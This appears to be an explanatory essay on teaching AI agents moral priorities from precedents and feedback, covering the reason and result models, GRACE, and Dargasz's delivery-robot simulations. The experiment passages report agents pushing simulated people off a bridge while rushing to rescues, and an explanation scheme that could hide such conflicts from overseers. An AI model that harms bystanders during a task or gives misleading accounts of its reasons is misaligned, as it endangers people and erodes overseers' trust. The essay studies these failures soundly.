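Suppose a company sues a rival for copying its secret recipe. Three facts matter:

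- ***p*₁:** the rival had signed a promise to keep the recipe secret.
- ***p*₂:** the company kept the recipe in a safe.
- ***d*₁:** a chemist could work out the recipe by analysing the product.

Lawyers call such facts *factors*. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ favour the plaintiff (the company), and *d*₁ favours the defendant (the rival). The court finds for the company because of the promise, *p*₁.

In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto (2022) sets out what later courts should take from such a decision. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A court that decides for one side because of a reason *R* ranks *R*, and every larger reason that contains it, above every reason for the other side that held in the case. Let *X* be the set of factors in the case, *U* a reason for the losing side and *V* a reason for the winning side. Then *U* < *V* if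 and only if *U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*. The recipe decision therefore ranks both {*p*₁} and {*p*₁, *p*₂} above {*d*₁}.

A collection of cases is *consistent* if no two cases rank the same pair of reasons in opposite orders. A later court may decide in any way that keeps the collection consistent. The table applies this test to two new disputes.

| Factors in the new case | Possible decision | Ranking it would add | Allowed? |
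|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁, *d*₁ | For the plaintiff because of *p*₁ | {*p*₁} above {*d*₁} | Yes |
| *p*₁, *d*₁ | For the defendant because of *d*₁ | {*d*₁} above {*p*₁} | No |
| *p*₁, *d*₁, *d*₂ | For the plaintiff because of *p*₁ | {*p*₁} above {*d*₁, *d*₂} | Yes |
| *p*₁, *d*₁, *d*₂ | For the defendant because of *d*₁ | {*d*₁} above {*p*₁} | No |
| *p*₁, *d*₁, *d*₂ | For the defendant because of *d*₁ and *d*₂ | {*d*₁, *d*₂} above {*p*₁} | Yes |

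In the dispute with only *p*₁ and *d*₁, this company had no safe, but it must still win because the earlier court said the promise was enough to outweigh the ease of analysis and did not rely on the safe.

In the other dispute, the company had also shown the recipe to visitors at a trade fair (*d*₂). The court may find for the rival because of *d*₁ and *d*₂ together, since no court has yet compared that pair with a promise. Lawyers call this distinguishing the precedent. The court cannot rely on *d*₁ alone, even though the rival would win either way, because that would contradict the earlier ranking.

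The court could also rely on *d*₂ alone. A later defendant with only *d*₂ in his favour would then have to win against a plaintiff with only *p*₁, whereas a decision based on both factors leaves that case open. So the choice of reason can affect later cases even when it makes no difference to the current parties.

#### Learning from outcomes alone

A more cautious account, the *result model*, does not use the reason the court gave. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, a precedent settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it includes all the factors that supported the earlier outcome and no additional factors against it. The company without a safe has a weaker case than the first company, so the precedent does not settle the dispute under the result model.

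*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which every court's reason contains all the factors for the winning side. The first decision then ranks {*p*₁, *p*₂} above {*d*₁}, but does not determine how {*p*₁} alone ranks against {*d*₁}.

The result model suits archives that record facts and outcomes but no reasons. The reason model supports more inferences from each case, provided the stated reason is right. If the first judge would have decided differently without the safe but forgot to mention it, the reason model yields a conclusion she would reject.

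#### Combining factors

Ranking sets of factors also helps with reasons whose strength adds up. With Horty's default rules, each group of such reasons needed its own rule in advance, but in this approach a court ranks a group only when a case requires it.

With ten factors on each side, there are still over a million possible pairs of opposing reasons to compare. Canavotto points out that a program can check consistency by comparing only the stated reasons in pairs of opposing cases. With 50 cases on each side, that means 2,500 pairs.

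The model assumes that each factor always favours the same side, and that adding a factor for the winning side never weakens its case. Moral reasons often violate these assumptions, so a designer would have to treat, for example, a patient's wish to be alone during a crisis as a separate factor from the same wish at other times.

### Building up norms piece by piece

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that we should think of courts as generating a shared order of priority among reasons, not as making and modifying rules. He describes the procedure as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances".

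Canavotto and Horty proposed using this procedure to teach machines in a 2022 paper, *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes Canavotto's summary of the research, which also involves Eric Pacuit. One possible application is a robot that looks after children.

Suppose a girl asks to play outside in the rain. Her mother says yes because her homework is done. The robot records the facts, the decision and the reason. A week later the girl has done her homework and it is raining again, but she has a cough. Her father may keep her in because of the rain and the cough, but not because of the rain alone. The parents have now ranked three considerations without having to write a list or foresee the cough.

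Each parent also has to respect what the other has decided, which gives the child some protection against arbitrary treatment. But precedents leave many cases open. A judge can settle these with her own judgment, which the robot lacks until someone supplies it. If there is time, the robot should ask a parent when its precedents allow either answer.

### Adding a rule after a mistake

The precedents in this model are decisions made by people, but a system can also act first and learn from criticism. Baum and colleagues, who credit Canavotto and Horty's paper as their inspiration, start their parcel-carrying agent with no default rules or priorities. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes how such an agent learns. At first it passes a drowning person and continues its delivery. A moral judge tells it that the person in the water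 was a reason for a rescue, and it acquires that rule. Later feedback can teach it to prioritize rescuing over keeping clear of people on the bridge.

In GRACE, Jahn and colleagues give this role to a *moral advisor*, which might be a user, an expert committee, a system of norms for the domain, or a mixture of these. The advisor's feedback specifies the act that was wrong, the type of action expected instead, and the reason for expecting it.

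1. Work out whether the reason theory was at fault, or whether the agent did something the theory had ruled out.
2. If the theory was at fault, look for a default rule that leads from the reason to the expected type of action. Add one if it is missing.
3. Rank that rule above every other rule that was triggered in the case.

This is how the therapy assistant learned to rank preventing harm above privacy. It did not learn how to rank preventing harm against the patient's wishes, because the patient had expressed none in that case.

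In their example of step 1, Jahn and colleagues conclude that the theory was at fault because it did not permit the expected type of action. This test can miss a faulty theory. Suppose the theory permits both reporting a danger and staying silent, the assistant stays silent, and the advisor says it should have reported. The theory permitted reporting, but it still needs correcting because it should not have permitted silence. A better test is whether the theory *required* the expected action. The system should separately check whether the agent broke the theory, since an agent can break a theory that is also wrong.

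The main advantage of this method is that every priority comes from a case and a reason that somebody gave. If asked why harm outranks privacy, the assistant could cite the case in which its supervisor said so. A designer can't offer anything comparable for numerical weights that an algorithm has fitted to a set of decisions.

A disadvantage is that the agent must fail to rescue someone from the water before it learns to rescue people, so the early lessons should take place in simulation. The system also learns only from objections, so it can't distinguish an advisor who approves of a decision from one who wasn't watching.

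### When a ranking goes further than the case

Suppose a robot childminder works in a small flat and has three rules:

- **Baby:** if the baby is crying, go to the baby.
- **Pot:** if a pot is boiling over, go to the kitchen.
- **Bath:** if a child is in the bath, stay within earshot.

One evening all three rules are triggered. The robot can hear the bathroom from anywhere in the flat, so Bath conflicts with nothing. Baby and Pot conflict, and neither is ranked above the other. The robot picks the kitchen. A parent objects that it should have gone to the front door, because the toddler had opened that door. The robot adds a rule called Door.

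GRACE ranks the new rule above every triggered rule. Baum and colleagues rank it only above the rules in the agent's chosen scenario, here Pot and Bath. The table compares both rankings with what the parent's judgment supports.

| Method | Door above Baby? | Door above Pot? | Door above Bath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baum and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank above conflicting rules only | Yes | Yes | No |

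In this example, Baum and colleagues' update does not make the agent put the new obligation first in similar situations, although they say it does. If the same evening happens again, Door and Baby are unranked, so the robot may go to the baby and leave the toddler at an open door, a failure that GRACE avoids.

But both methods rank Door above Bath, although the parent never chose between them. This does no harm in the flat, but if the family rents a house with an upstairs bathroom and the toddler opens the front door, the robot will go downstairs, out of earshot of the child in the bath. The robot might be right to go, but nobody decided that it should. The system should rank the new rule above only those triggered rules that conflicted with the expected action in the case that prompted it.

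Even then, an order among single rules can decide cases that the precedents don't settle. Suppose the parents rank Door above Baby one day and Door above Bath on another. In the rented house, going to the door might mean leaving both a crying baby and a child in the bath. The robot will go, because its order compares Door with each rule separately. The reason model would leave this case open, since no precedent includes both reasons for staying upstairs.

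*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making* presents it as a strength that a learned theory applies wherever the same morally relevant facts hold. However, an excessive ranking stays hidden until it applies in a new situation. If the system stores the case behind each priority, the designers can look for such rankings in advance by listing the priorities between rules that have never conflicted in a recorded case, and those between a rule and a combination of rules that nobody has considered.

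### When two pieces of feedback form a cycle

Later, the toddler opens the front door again while the baby is crying. The robot goes to the door. The father, who was standing in the doorway the whole time, says the robot should have gone to the baby, because the baby was crying. The update now ranks Baby above Door, but Door is already ranked above Baby.

Under Horty's definition of defeat, Door and Baby now defeat each other. Neither can be binding, so the only proper scenario contains neither rule, and the robot may go on loading the dishwasher. This is worse than a conflict with no ranking, which would have required the robot to follow one rule or the other.

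Baum and colleagues' published procedure has no safeguard against circular priorities, since it adds priorities and never removes any. A simple check would catch them. Before ranking Baby above Door, the system should check whether existing priorities already place Door above Baby, directly or through other rules. For example, if Door outranks Pot and Pot outranks Baby, ranking Baby above Door creates a loop that can't be detected by checking any single pair of rules.

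If there is such a chain, the system should leave the order as it is and show the father both cases. If he has changed his mind, the system can delete the old priority. More likely, he will point out that he was at the door himself on the second occasion.

His presence undercuts the reason for going to the door without being a reason for going to the baby. GRACE's feedback can't express this, because it always pairs a reason with a type of action, and "disregard Door" is not an action. The father could instead teach a rule for when the baby is crying *and* he is at the door, and rank it above Door. That would settle this conflict, but he would need another such rule for the boiling pot. A better solution would be to let advisors also say in their feedback which existing rule a fact undercuts.

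### When a relevant fact is missing

Now suppose the robot can't recognise the father. On both occasions, the only relevant facts it records are that the toddler had opened the door and the baby was crying, but the parents expected different actions.

In the reason model, two cases with the same factors and opposite outcomes are always inconsistent, whatever reasons the teachers give. Other contradictions arise only because someone stated a reason too briefly. For example, a court that finds for the defendant "because of *d*₁" in a case that also contains *d*₂ contradicts the recipe decision, but it would not have done so if it had cited both factors.

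To tell these apart, the system can replace each stated reason with all the factors that favoured the winning side, which turns the reason model into the result model. If the contradiction disappears, a stated reason probably left out a factor. If it remains, no choice of reasons will remove it, and either a factor is missing from the records or one of the decisions is wrong. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example of a contradiction that remains. A defendant wins although he has fewer factors on his side, and more against him, than a defendant who lost. A third case can then resemble both precedents so closely that the model requires opposite outcomes for it.

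A correction that doesn't work can also reveal a missing fact. Jahn and colleagues note that the advisor usually sees only part of the situation, and not necessarily the same part as the agent. If the assistant receives only text and a therapist tells it to report a danger because the patient sounded drunk, it will add a rule that is never triggered. To catch this, the system can replay the criticised case after every update. If the revised theory still doesn't require the expected action, the advisor has cited something that the system can't detect.

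To fix this, the designers have to add the fact to the system's vocabulary and give the system a way to detect it. They should also check the old cases for the new factor, because the reason model treats an unrecorded factor as absent. Otherwise, a later court could distinguish any old case by citing the new factor, even if it had been present in that case.

### When the teachers disagree

Two parents may agree on every fact and still want different things. Their conflicting decisions look just like a contradiction caused by a missing fact, but adding facts won't resolve the conflict, and the decisions will tend to divide according to who made them. The system can detect this pattern only if it records who made each decision.

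Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people's feedback may be inconsistent, but leave the problem for later research. For a first implementation, they planned an automated judge that gives only consistent feedback. This is reasonable for testing the rest of the system, but it leaves out one of the hardest parts of learning from people.

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalises some of the ways courts handle conflicting precedents. Its model includes the hierarchy of courts, which courts bind which others, and the order in which cases were decided. A case is not binding if a court with the authority to overrule it has done so, or if it was decided *per incuriam*, which roughly means in ignorance of a binding authority. A hospital could adopt similar rules for the people who teach its systems. A consultant's correction could override a trainee's, and a correction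 from someone who hadn't seen the consultant's ruling would not count.

Parents have no such hierarchy. Canavotto proposes accepting the existing contradictions and forbidding new ones. Her example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to pay income tax there, while their home country wants to keep taxing them.

| Person | In favour of the home country | In favour of the person | Decision |
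|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Home country, because of the short stay |
| Mrs B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Mrs B, because of the job |
| Mr C | Only one month abroad, house at home | Permanent job abroad | ? |

The first two decisions contradict each other. Mr A's ranks the short stay above the job, and Mrs B's does the reverse. To find for Mr C, a court would have to rank his job above a short stay and a house combined. This would contradict Mr A's case, which implies that any reason that includes the short stay outranks the job. The contradiction would be new, because Mrs B had no house and so her case doesn't rank the job above both. A decision for the home country because of the short stay would only repeat the ranking in Mr A's case, so the home country must win.

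Canavotto proves that this method never requires opposite outcomes and always leaves at least one decision open, however contradictory the precedents are. The method also has a quick test, which forbids a proposed decision if at least one precedent opposes it and none supports it. A precedent supports the decision if it went the same way for a reason contained in the reason now proposed, and the losing side had at least all the factors it has in the new case.

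Sometimes each side has precedents that support a decision in its favor and others that oppose it. Canavotto suggests preferring the decision that fewer precedents oppose, as long as it has at least as much support as its rival. Counting precedents makes sense for courts that reached their decisions independently. In a household, it would give a parent who corrects the robot every day more weight than one who does so once a month, so the robot should count teachers instead of corrections. With two parents, this will often produce a tie, and the robot should then show them the conflicting cases and ask them to agree on an answer.

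## Making a trained agent act on the derived reasons

A default rule such as "if the baby is crying, go to the baby" recommends a type of action without specifying how a robot should move its wheels. The robot has to turn that recommendation into hundreds of small movements while continuing its job. Neural networks trained by trial and error can learn to do this, but it is difficult to connect them to the rules so that the derived reasons govern what the robot does.

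### One policy for every consideration

Most trained agents repeat two steps. The agent updates its internal state with its latest observation, and a policy π turns that state into an action. Jahn and colleagues object that this one function has to contain the agent's task, the moral limits on how it may pursue the task, and the way the two combine. They call this the *flattening problem* and attribute four faults to it:

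- **Opacity:** people can't find the grounds for a decision in the policy.
- **Brittleness:** moral limits that are only implicit in the policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.
- **No point at which to contest:** people affected by a decision have no particular part of the policy to challenge or revise.
- **Difficulty of verification:** inspectors must check the policy as a whole, because it has no separate parts.

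Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' training algorithm illustrates the problem. It combines several reward functions into one, multiplying the moral rewards by a weight just large enough to ensure that the best policy always puts morality first. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, Lisa Dargasz applied this method to a simulated delivery robot that may have to rescue people from a river. The weight was 0.53 if the robot always started in the same corner, but 3.56 if it could start anywhere. The higher weight comes from a situation in which the robot is about to deliver its parcel and has to turn back to rescue someone. A rescue is no more important in that situation, so the weight reflects the layout of the map as well as the moral priority.

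However, a policy can merge considerations and still be readable. The hospital robot adds moral strength to usefulness, and people can read its calculation. Separate neural networks for morality and for the task would both be opaque, so dividing the policy makes it more readable only if the designers write one of the parts as explicit rules.

### Three modules instead of one policy

GRACE replaces the single policy with three modules that act in turn:

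1. The *moral module* works out which of the facts in its reason theory hold, and derives a set of permissible types of action.
2. The *decision-making module* contains the original agent, such as a language model or a robot's neural network. It receives the permissible types and proposes a specific action that serves its task.
3. The *guard* checks whether the proposed action belongs to a permissible type. If not, the guard blocks it and may ask for another.

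The moral module works with types of action because the same movement can be described in several ways. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that someone who moves a finger may also be pulling a trigger and committing murder. Moral reasons usually concern descriptions like "committing murder". In GRACE, a *primitive action* is something the agent can do directly, such as dialling a number. A *macro action* is a sequence of primitive actions and the states they lead to. A *macro action type*, such as "report the danger", is a condition that some macro actions satisfy.

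Suppose the therapy assistant is allowed to report that its patient is about to hurt himself, and it proposes to dial a number. The guard can block the call if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service. But dialling only starts the report, and the assistant might call the right number and then name the wrong park. The guard therefore has to predict the rest of the report before approving the call. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings this check will be "probabilistic at best".

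The therapy assistant is a worked example that they have not tested. They plan to measure how much GRACE reduces an agent's performance, how reliably the agent keeps to its norms, whether it can learn from real overseers, and how good its justifications are. They also cite two proof-of-concept programs by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Her thesis describes experiments with an earlier version of the design.

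### A delivery robot on a bridge

The main simulation puts the parcel-carrying agent on a seven-by-seven grid, where a bridge crosses a river. People walk about and may fall into the water at certain spots. The agent can also knock someone off the bridge by walking into them. Nobody can get out of the water without the agent's help.

A programmed judge teaches the agent its two rules, which are to carry out the rescue and not to push anyone off the bridge. The rescue takes priority and must be as quick as possible.

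Dargasz classifies the duty not to push as a *constraint* and the duty to rescue as a *goal*. The agent can continue its delivery while respecting a constraint, so a filter called a *shield* removes any action that would violate it. A filter can't make the agent carry out a rescue, so when the duty to rescue is binding, a separate network takes control until nobody is left in the water.

The agent uses three neural networks, which Dargasz trained separately before it learned any rules:

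- The **delivery network** received a reward for reaching the destination, and trained for 3,000 episodes, or runs of the simulation.
- The **rescue network** also trained for 3,000 episodes. It received a reward only when the last person left the water, because a reward for each rescue might have taught it to push people in.
- The **bridge-guarding network** learned from 30,000 single steps to find the action most likely to push someone off. The shield blocks any action that this network scores above 0.8.

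Finally, the agent spent 100 episodes with the judge.

The networks also affect the derivation. The agent checks whether its two duties conflict by comparing the actions that satisfy each. It counts only the rescue network's chosen action as satisfying the duty to rescue, and any action that passes the shield as satisfying the duty not to push. The duties therefore conflict if the rescue network's choice doesn't pass the shield.

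### Comparison with a multi-objective agent

Dargasz tested the agent in 1,000 episodes and compared it with an agent trained for 30,000 episodes using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, with a weight of 3.45. This method is a form of *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent to pursue several goals at once.

| Result in 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Multi-objective agent |
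|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents made a rescue whenever someone was in the water. The multi-objective agent made more rescues because it had learned where a person would fall in and went there first to wait. The reason-based agent often ended the episode by completing its delivery before anyone fell in.

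The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes and pushed 44 people, each while it was on its way to a rescue. Dargasz inspected the bridge-guarding network and found that it gave high scores only to moves onto an occupied bridge square. This is good evidence that the agent acted on the priority it had learned.

But the pushes were unnecessary, because the agent had enough time to let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the person in the water, as the multi-objective agent did. Dargasz replies that the judge did not know how long people could stay afloat, so it was reasonable to teach the agent to hurry. She adds that the multi-objective agent had learned details specific to one simulation, such as the fixed drowning time and the place where people fell in.

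Her reply is convincing about the place, since a robot that waited there would be useless on another river, but less convincing about the bridge. Not knowing how much time there is does not justify acting as if there were none, particularly when hurrying endangers a second person. Many people also think, as Dargasz notes, that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. They would reject the ranking altogether, though stating it explicitly at least makes this objection easy to raise.

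The multi-objective agent in the comparison also learned from only one version of the simulation, in which the drowning time was fixed. It could not have relied on that time if it had varied. Dargasz suggests testing the agent with varying drowning times in future work, using a different algorithm, since the one she used requires every action to have a single, definite result.

### When the outcome is uncertain

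Dargasz then made the results of actions uncertain, without retraining the reason-based agent. A collision on the bridge now had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water, and anyone there had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. Every episode started with one person in the water and another in the agent's way.

| Chance of drowning per step | People pushed in 1,000 episodes | Rescues |
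|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

The agent hurried to the rescue in all three conditions. Dargasz counts this as *moral robustness*, meaning that morally insignificant changes in the situation don't produce morally significant changes in behaviour. An increase from 10% to 11% should not reverse the order of two duties, but she points out that it could in an agent that maximises a combined reward.

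However, the agent is just as insensitive to large changes. If the bridge clears after one step, waiting reduces the drowning person's chance of survival by a tenth in the first condition. Hurrying puts a second person in the same danger nearly half the time, so waiting seems better. At 30%, waiting reduces the drowning person's chance by three tenths, and the choice is closer. The agent can't consider these differences because its rules contain no probabilities. Dargasz accepts that this is a serious limitation, and that strict priorities are open to the charge of fanaticism, which means following a rule even when it leads to catastrophe.

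One of her proposed solutions is to let the priority depend on the expected outcome. A further rule could rank not pushing above rescue whenever the agent has a safe action that leaves the expected result of the rescue above some threshold. People could then see the threshold in the rule and dispute it.

Dargasz also considers relaxing what counts as a rescue, so that any sufficiently good attempt satisfies the duty. She warns that this could make the explanation misleading. The agent might wait at the bridge while someone was drowning, and its record would show it fulfilling both duties and finding no conflict. The threshold that made waiting count as rescuing would not appear in the reason theory.

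She also suggests using three duties, from strongest to weakest: rescue people before they drown, don't push anyone, and rescue people as quickly as possible. If there is time to wait, waiting doesn't conflict with the first duty, and the second outranks the third, so the agent waits. This seems the best solution because the agent could explain its behaviour in ordinary terms, such as "I waited because there was time." It would still need an estimate of how long the person could stay afloat, which would probably have to come from a neural network.

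### Moving the agent to another map

To test how well the agents adapted, Dargasz changed two maps that each had two bridges. On one, people now fell into the water from a bridge instead of from the shore. On the other, she moved a stationary person from the left bridge to the right, which blocked the agent's usual route.

| Change | Agent | Before retraining | Retrained parts | After retraining |
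|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place where people fall in | Reason-based | 99 rescues in 396 episodes with someone in the water | Rescue network | 417 rescues in 396 such episodes |
| Place where people fall in | Multi-objective | 61 rescues in 791 such episodes | Whole policy, with a new weight | 817 rescues in 817 such episodes |
| Blocked bridge | Reason-based | 438 people pushed | Bridge-guarding and delivery networks | Nobody pushed |
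| Blocked bridge | Multi-objective | 195 people pushed | Whole policy, with a new weight | Nobody pushed |

(Some episodes had more than one rescue.)

The agent's rules needed no changes, but its behaviour was still brittle. After the first change, the rescue network kept leading the agent to the old place. The reason-based agent had also learned a peculiarity of one simulation, though in its skills rather than its priorities. Dargasz thinks training on more varied maps could have prevented this, and the same is probably true of the multi-objective agent.

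These tests do support the claim that a divided agent is easier to repair. After the first change, Dargasz had to train only a new rescue network, for 7,000 episodes, while the multi-objective agent needed a new weight and another 30,000 episodes of training.

She also tried a larger map of nine by nine squares, with three bridges and four people. The reason-based agent delivered every parcel and made 568 rescues in 577 episodes with someone in the water. It pushed 40 people, the same number as the conflicts it detected. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' algorithm had not found a weight after two hours, so there is no comparison on this map. This counts against that algorithm, but not against multi-objective learning in general, since other methods don't require calculating the weight.

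### Checking the parts separately

Jahn and colleagues expect verification to be easier when inspectors can check each module separately. But modules that pass separate checks can still fail when combined. Dargasz trained one delivery network without the shield on a map with a blocked bridge, then switched the shield on. The network kept trying to cross the blocked bridge, and the shield kept stopping it. In 1,000 episodes starting from its usual corner, the agent pushed nobody but delivered nothing. After training with the shield on, it used the other bridge and delivered all 1,000 parcels without pushing anyone.

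This qualifies the claim that GRACE can contain agents of "virtually any design". A guard might prevent an existing agent from doing harm but also from doing its job. GRACE does send the agent the permissible types of action, but this helps only if the agent has learned another way to do that job.

Inspectors also need an independent standard for whether the agent has done its duty. Dargasz proves that whenever the rescue network is in control, the action it chooses satisfies all the duties the agent has accepted as binding. But in the proof, satisfying the duty to rescue means doing what the rescue network selects, so the agent was doing its duty even when the network led it to a place where nobody had fallen in. GRACE's guard could supply a better standard if it has its own way of predicting which actions lead to a rescue.

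Some duties are harder than others to enforce by blocking an agent's actions. "Never push anyone" is a *safety property*, which means that any violation happens at a definite moment. A guard that predicts collisions correctly can block the action that would cause one. "Everyone who falls in eventually gets out" is a *liveness property*, which means that no finite record can prove a violation, because the agent could always comply later. Adding a deadline, such as "before they drown", turns the duty into a safety property. But blocking actions still isn't enough to enforce it, because somebody has to pull the person out.

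### Objecting to how the agent carried out a duty

The judge could correct the bridge agent's rules and priorities, but it also objected to how the agent followed rules it had already learned. The judge required the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the bridge-guarding network had learned only to avoid collisions. It also required the agent to rescue whoever fell in first, but the rescue network went to whoever was nearest. In one example, the agent pushed someone in on its way to a rescue and then rescued that person first.

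These objections had no effect, because the agent disregarded them when it already had the right rules, and the networks had learned their behaviour from rewards that Dargasz had written. She suggests that the agent could also learn its rewards from the judge's feedback. GRACE would pass such an objection to the module responsible. If that module is a neural network, it may need retraining, so correcting the agent's conduct could take much longer than correcting a rule.

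This matters for agents that act too often for anyone to approve each action. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She sets its norms in advance, later reads its logs and justifications, and revises the norms. They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and link each to a different locus of responsibility.

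The disagreement over whom to rescue first looks like a failure to translate the rule into behaviour, because the rule was right but the agent did not do what the judge had meant by it. If the group leader's log contained only derivations, she would see a sensible rule and a correct conclusion but no sign of this failure, so the log also needs to include what the agent did.

### Which parts the derivation explains

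Dargasz made a tool that draws the agent's rules as a graph and highlights the facts and duties that apply at each moment. The graph makes the derivation easy to follow, but the derivation is only one step in the decision.

| Step | In the bridge agent | In GRACE | Does the derivation explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the facts | The simulation supplies them | Moral module, perhaps with a neural network | No |
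| Finding conflicts between duties | Rescue and bridge-guarding networks | Moral module | It includes the conflict, but not how the agent found it |
| Applying rules and priorities | Default logic | Default logic | Yes |
| Choosing between equally permissible courses | Random choice | Original agent, often neural | No |
| Choosing a specific action | Delivery or rescue network | Original agent, often neural | No |
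| Checking the action | Shield that relies on a neural network | Guard, perhaps with neural components | It gives the duty to be checked, but not how the check works |

For example, the bridge agent could explain a push by saying that someone was drowning and that rescue took priority. This explanation would be faithful but incomplete. The two duties conflicted only because the rescue network had selected a move onto an occupied square and the bridge-guarding network had scored that move above the threshold of 0.8. With a higher threshold, the agent might have made the same move without recording a conflict.

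The derived duty can also be correct while the agent violates it. The agent detected no conflicts when it pushed 438 people off the newly blocked bridge. It had a duty not to push because a person was on the bridge, but the bridge-guarding network had not learned that this bridge was now dangerous. An explanation based on the derivation would have cited a duty that the agent was breaking.

### Valid reasoning from false facts

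The bridge experiments don't test grounding, because the agent gets its information about whether someone is in the water or on the bridge directly from the simulation. A real robot would have to work this out from its cameras, probably with a neural network.

Suppose a decision depends on three facts, and the robot recognises each with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of cases, so about one valid derivation in seven has at least one false premise. To get all three right 95% of the time, it would need about 98.3% accuracy on each. If the decision depended on ten facts, 95% accuracy on each would mean getting them all right only 60% of the time.

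Real errors may not be independent, since poor light could make a robot miss everything at once. For three facts, the proportion of cases without errors must lie between 85% and 95%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

The relevant number is how many facts the derivation depends on, which can be more than the explanation mentions. When the therapy assistant reports a danger, it may cite only the risk of harm. But its decision may also depend on the patient not having asked it to stay out of the matter, and on there being no sign that his message was a song lyric. If the assistant wrongly concludes that there was no such request or sign, its explanation may leave that out.

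A false premise doesn't always change the decision. If the bridge agent sees the drowning person but overlooks someone on the bridge, it will still go to the rescue, because rescue has priority. But its explanation will omit the defeated reason, so a reader won't learn that it put someone else in danger. If it overlooks the drowning person, it will continue its delivery and record no reason to do anything else.

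A language model might translate what people write into logical formulas. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, on a related task. Each of their 103 cases contains premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the confusion undercuts the refusal as a reason not to treat.

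The model translates each case into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times. The best combination of model and logic produced a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). A logic designed for obligation and permission worked best, while both models did poorly with ordinary first-order logic.

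Newer models may well do better, but a valid proof doesn't show that the translation is accurate. The model can rewrite the explanation until the proof works, so the final argument may differ from the original. The test also takes the premises as given, so it doesn't measure whether a system can tell that a real patient is confused. Users at least learn of a problem when a proof fails, but they get no warning when a valid derivation rests on a false premise.

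The system should therefore store the derivation with the evidence for each fact, such as the camera image or the sentence in the patient's message, and the recogniser's confidence. The patient could then point out that the assistant had misread him, without having to understand the network that made the mistake.

### The choice left to the network

Even when all the facts are correct, the rules may leave the most important choice open, as when they permit the therapy assistant either to report the danger or to follow the patient's wish. Jahn and colleagues see the original agent's neural flexibility as an advantage here, because the agent can estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself. A network may estimate this risk better than a short list of rules could.

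But the patient might want to dispute such an estimate. If the assistant calls for help because it estimates that the danger is severe, that severity is a reason for the call, even though it doesn't appear in the derivation. The designers could require the agent to pass its estimate to the moral module, where a rule would rank reporting above the wish if the risk exceeded a stated level. A network would still produce the estimate, but the record would show how it affected the decision.

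The written rules will not cover every choice. When the network chooses to call for help in such a case, the assistant needs a method for explaining neural networks to be able to tell the patient why.

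## Explaining a neural policy by its inputs or by a simpler copy

Suppose the therapy assistant uses a neural network to estimate the risk that its patient will hurt himself, and calls for help when the estimate reaches 0.5. Tonight the patient named a park and wrote at two in the morning. The designers can change these two inputs and rerun the network.

| Named a place? | Late at night? | Estimated risk |
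|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

When the network has only two inputs, the table fully describes how it uses them. Nobody could write out such a table for thousands of inputs, so post-hoc methods give only part of it.

| Method | Question it answers | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of an image would change the output most if they changed very slightly? | A cause, but only for tiny changes |
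| LIME | Which few inputs best predict the output in cases close to this one? | A correlation across artificially altered cases, and so a rough guide to causes |
| Shapley values | How much does each input add to the output, averaged over every order of adding them? | A cause or a correlation, depending on how the method fills in missing inputs |
| Counterfactual input | What is the smallest change that would have led to a different decision? | A cause |
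| Distilled decision tree | Which simple rules choose the same actions as the network? | A correlation |

None of these methods establishes a normative reason. They might show that the late hour raised the estimate. That could be because few people are around at night to help, which is a good reason for concern, or because the clinic's night staff happened to record the most serious training cases, which is not a good reason.

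### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part matters to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, where *x* is the image and *S* is the network's score for an action or a label. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. It can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, even if removing a whole object would change the score a lot. *Integrated gradients* address this by adding up the gradients over a series of images between a blank baseline and the actual image.

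These maps show where a network is sensitive, but not how it uses the information there. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a dog for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

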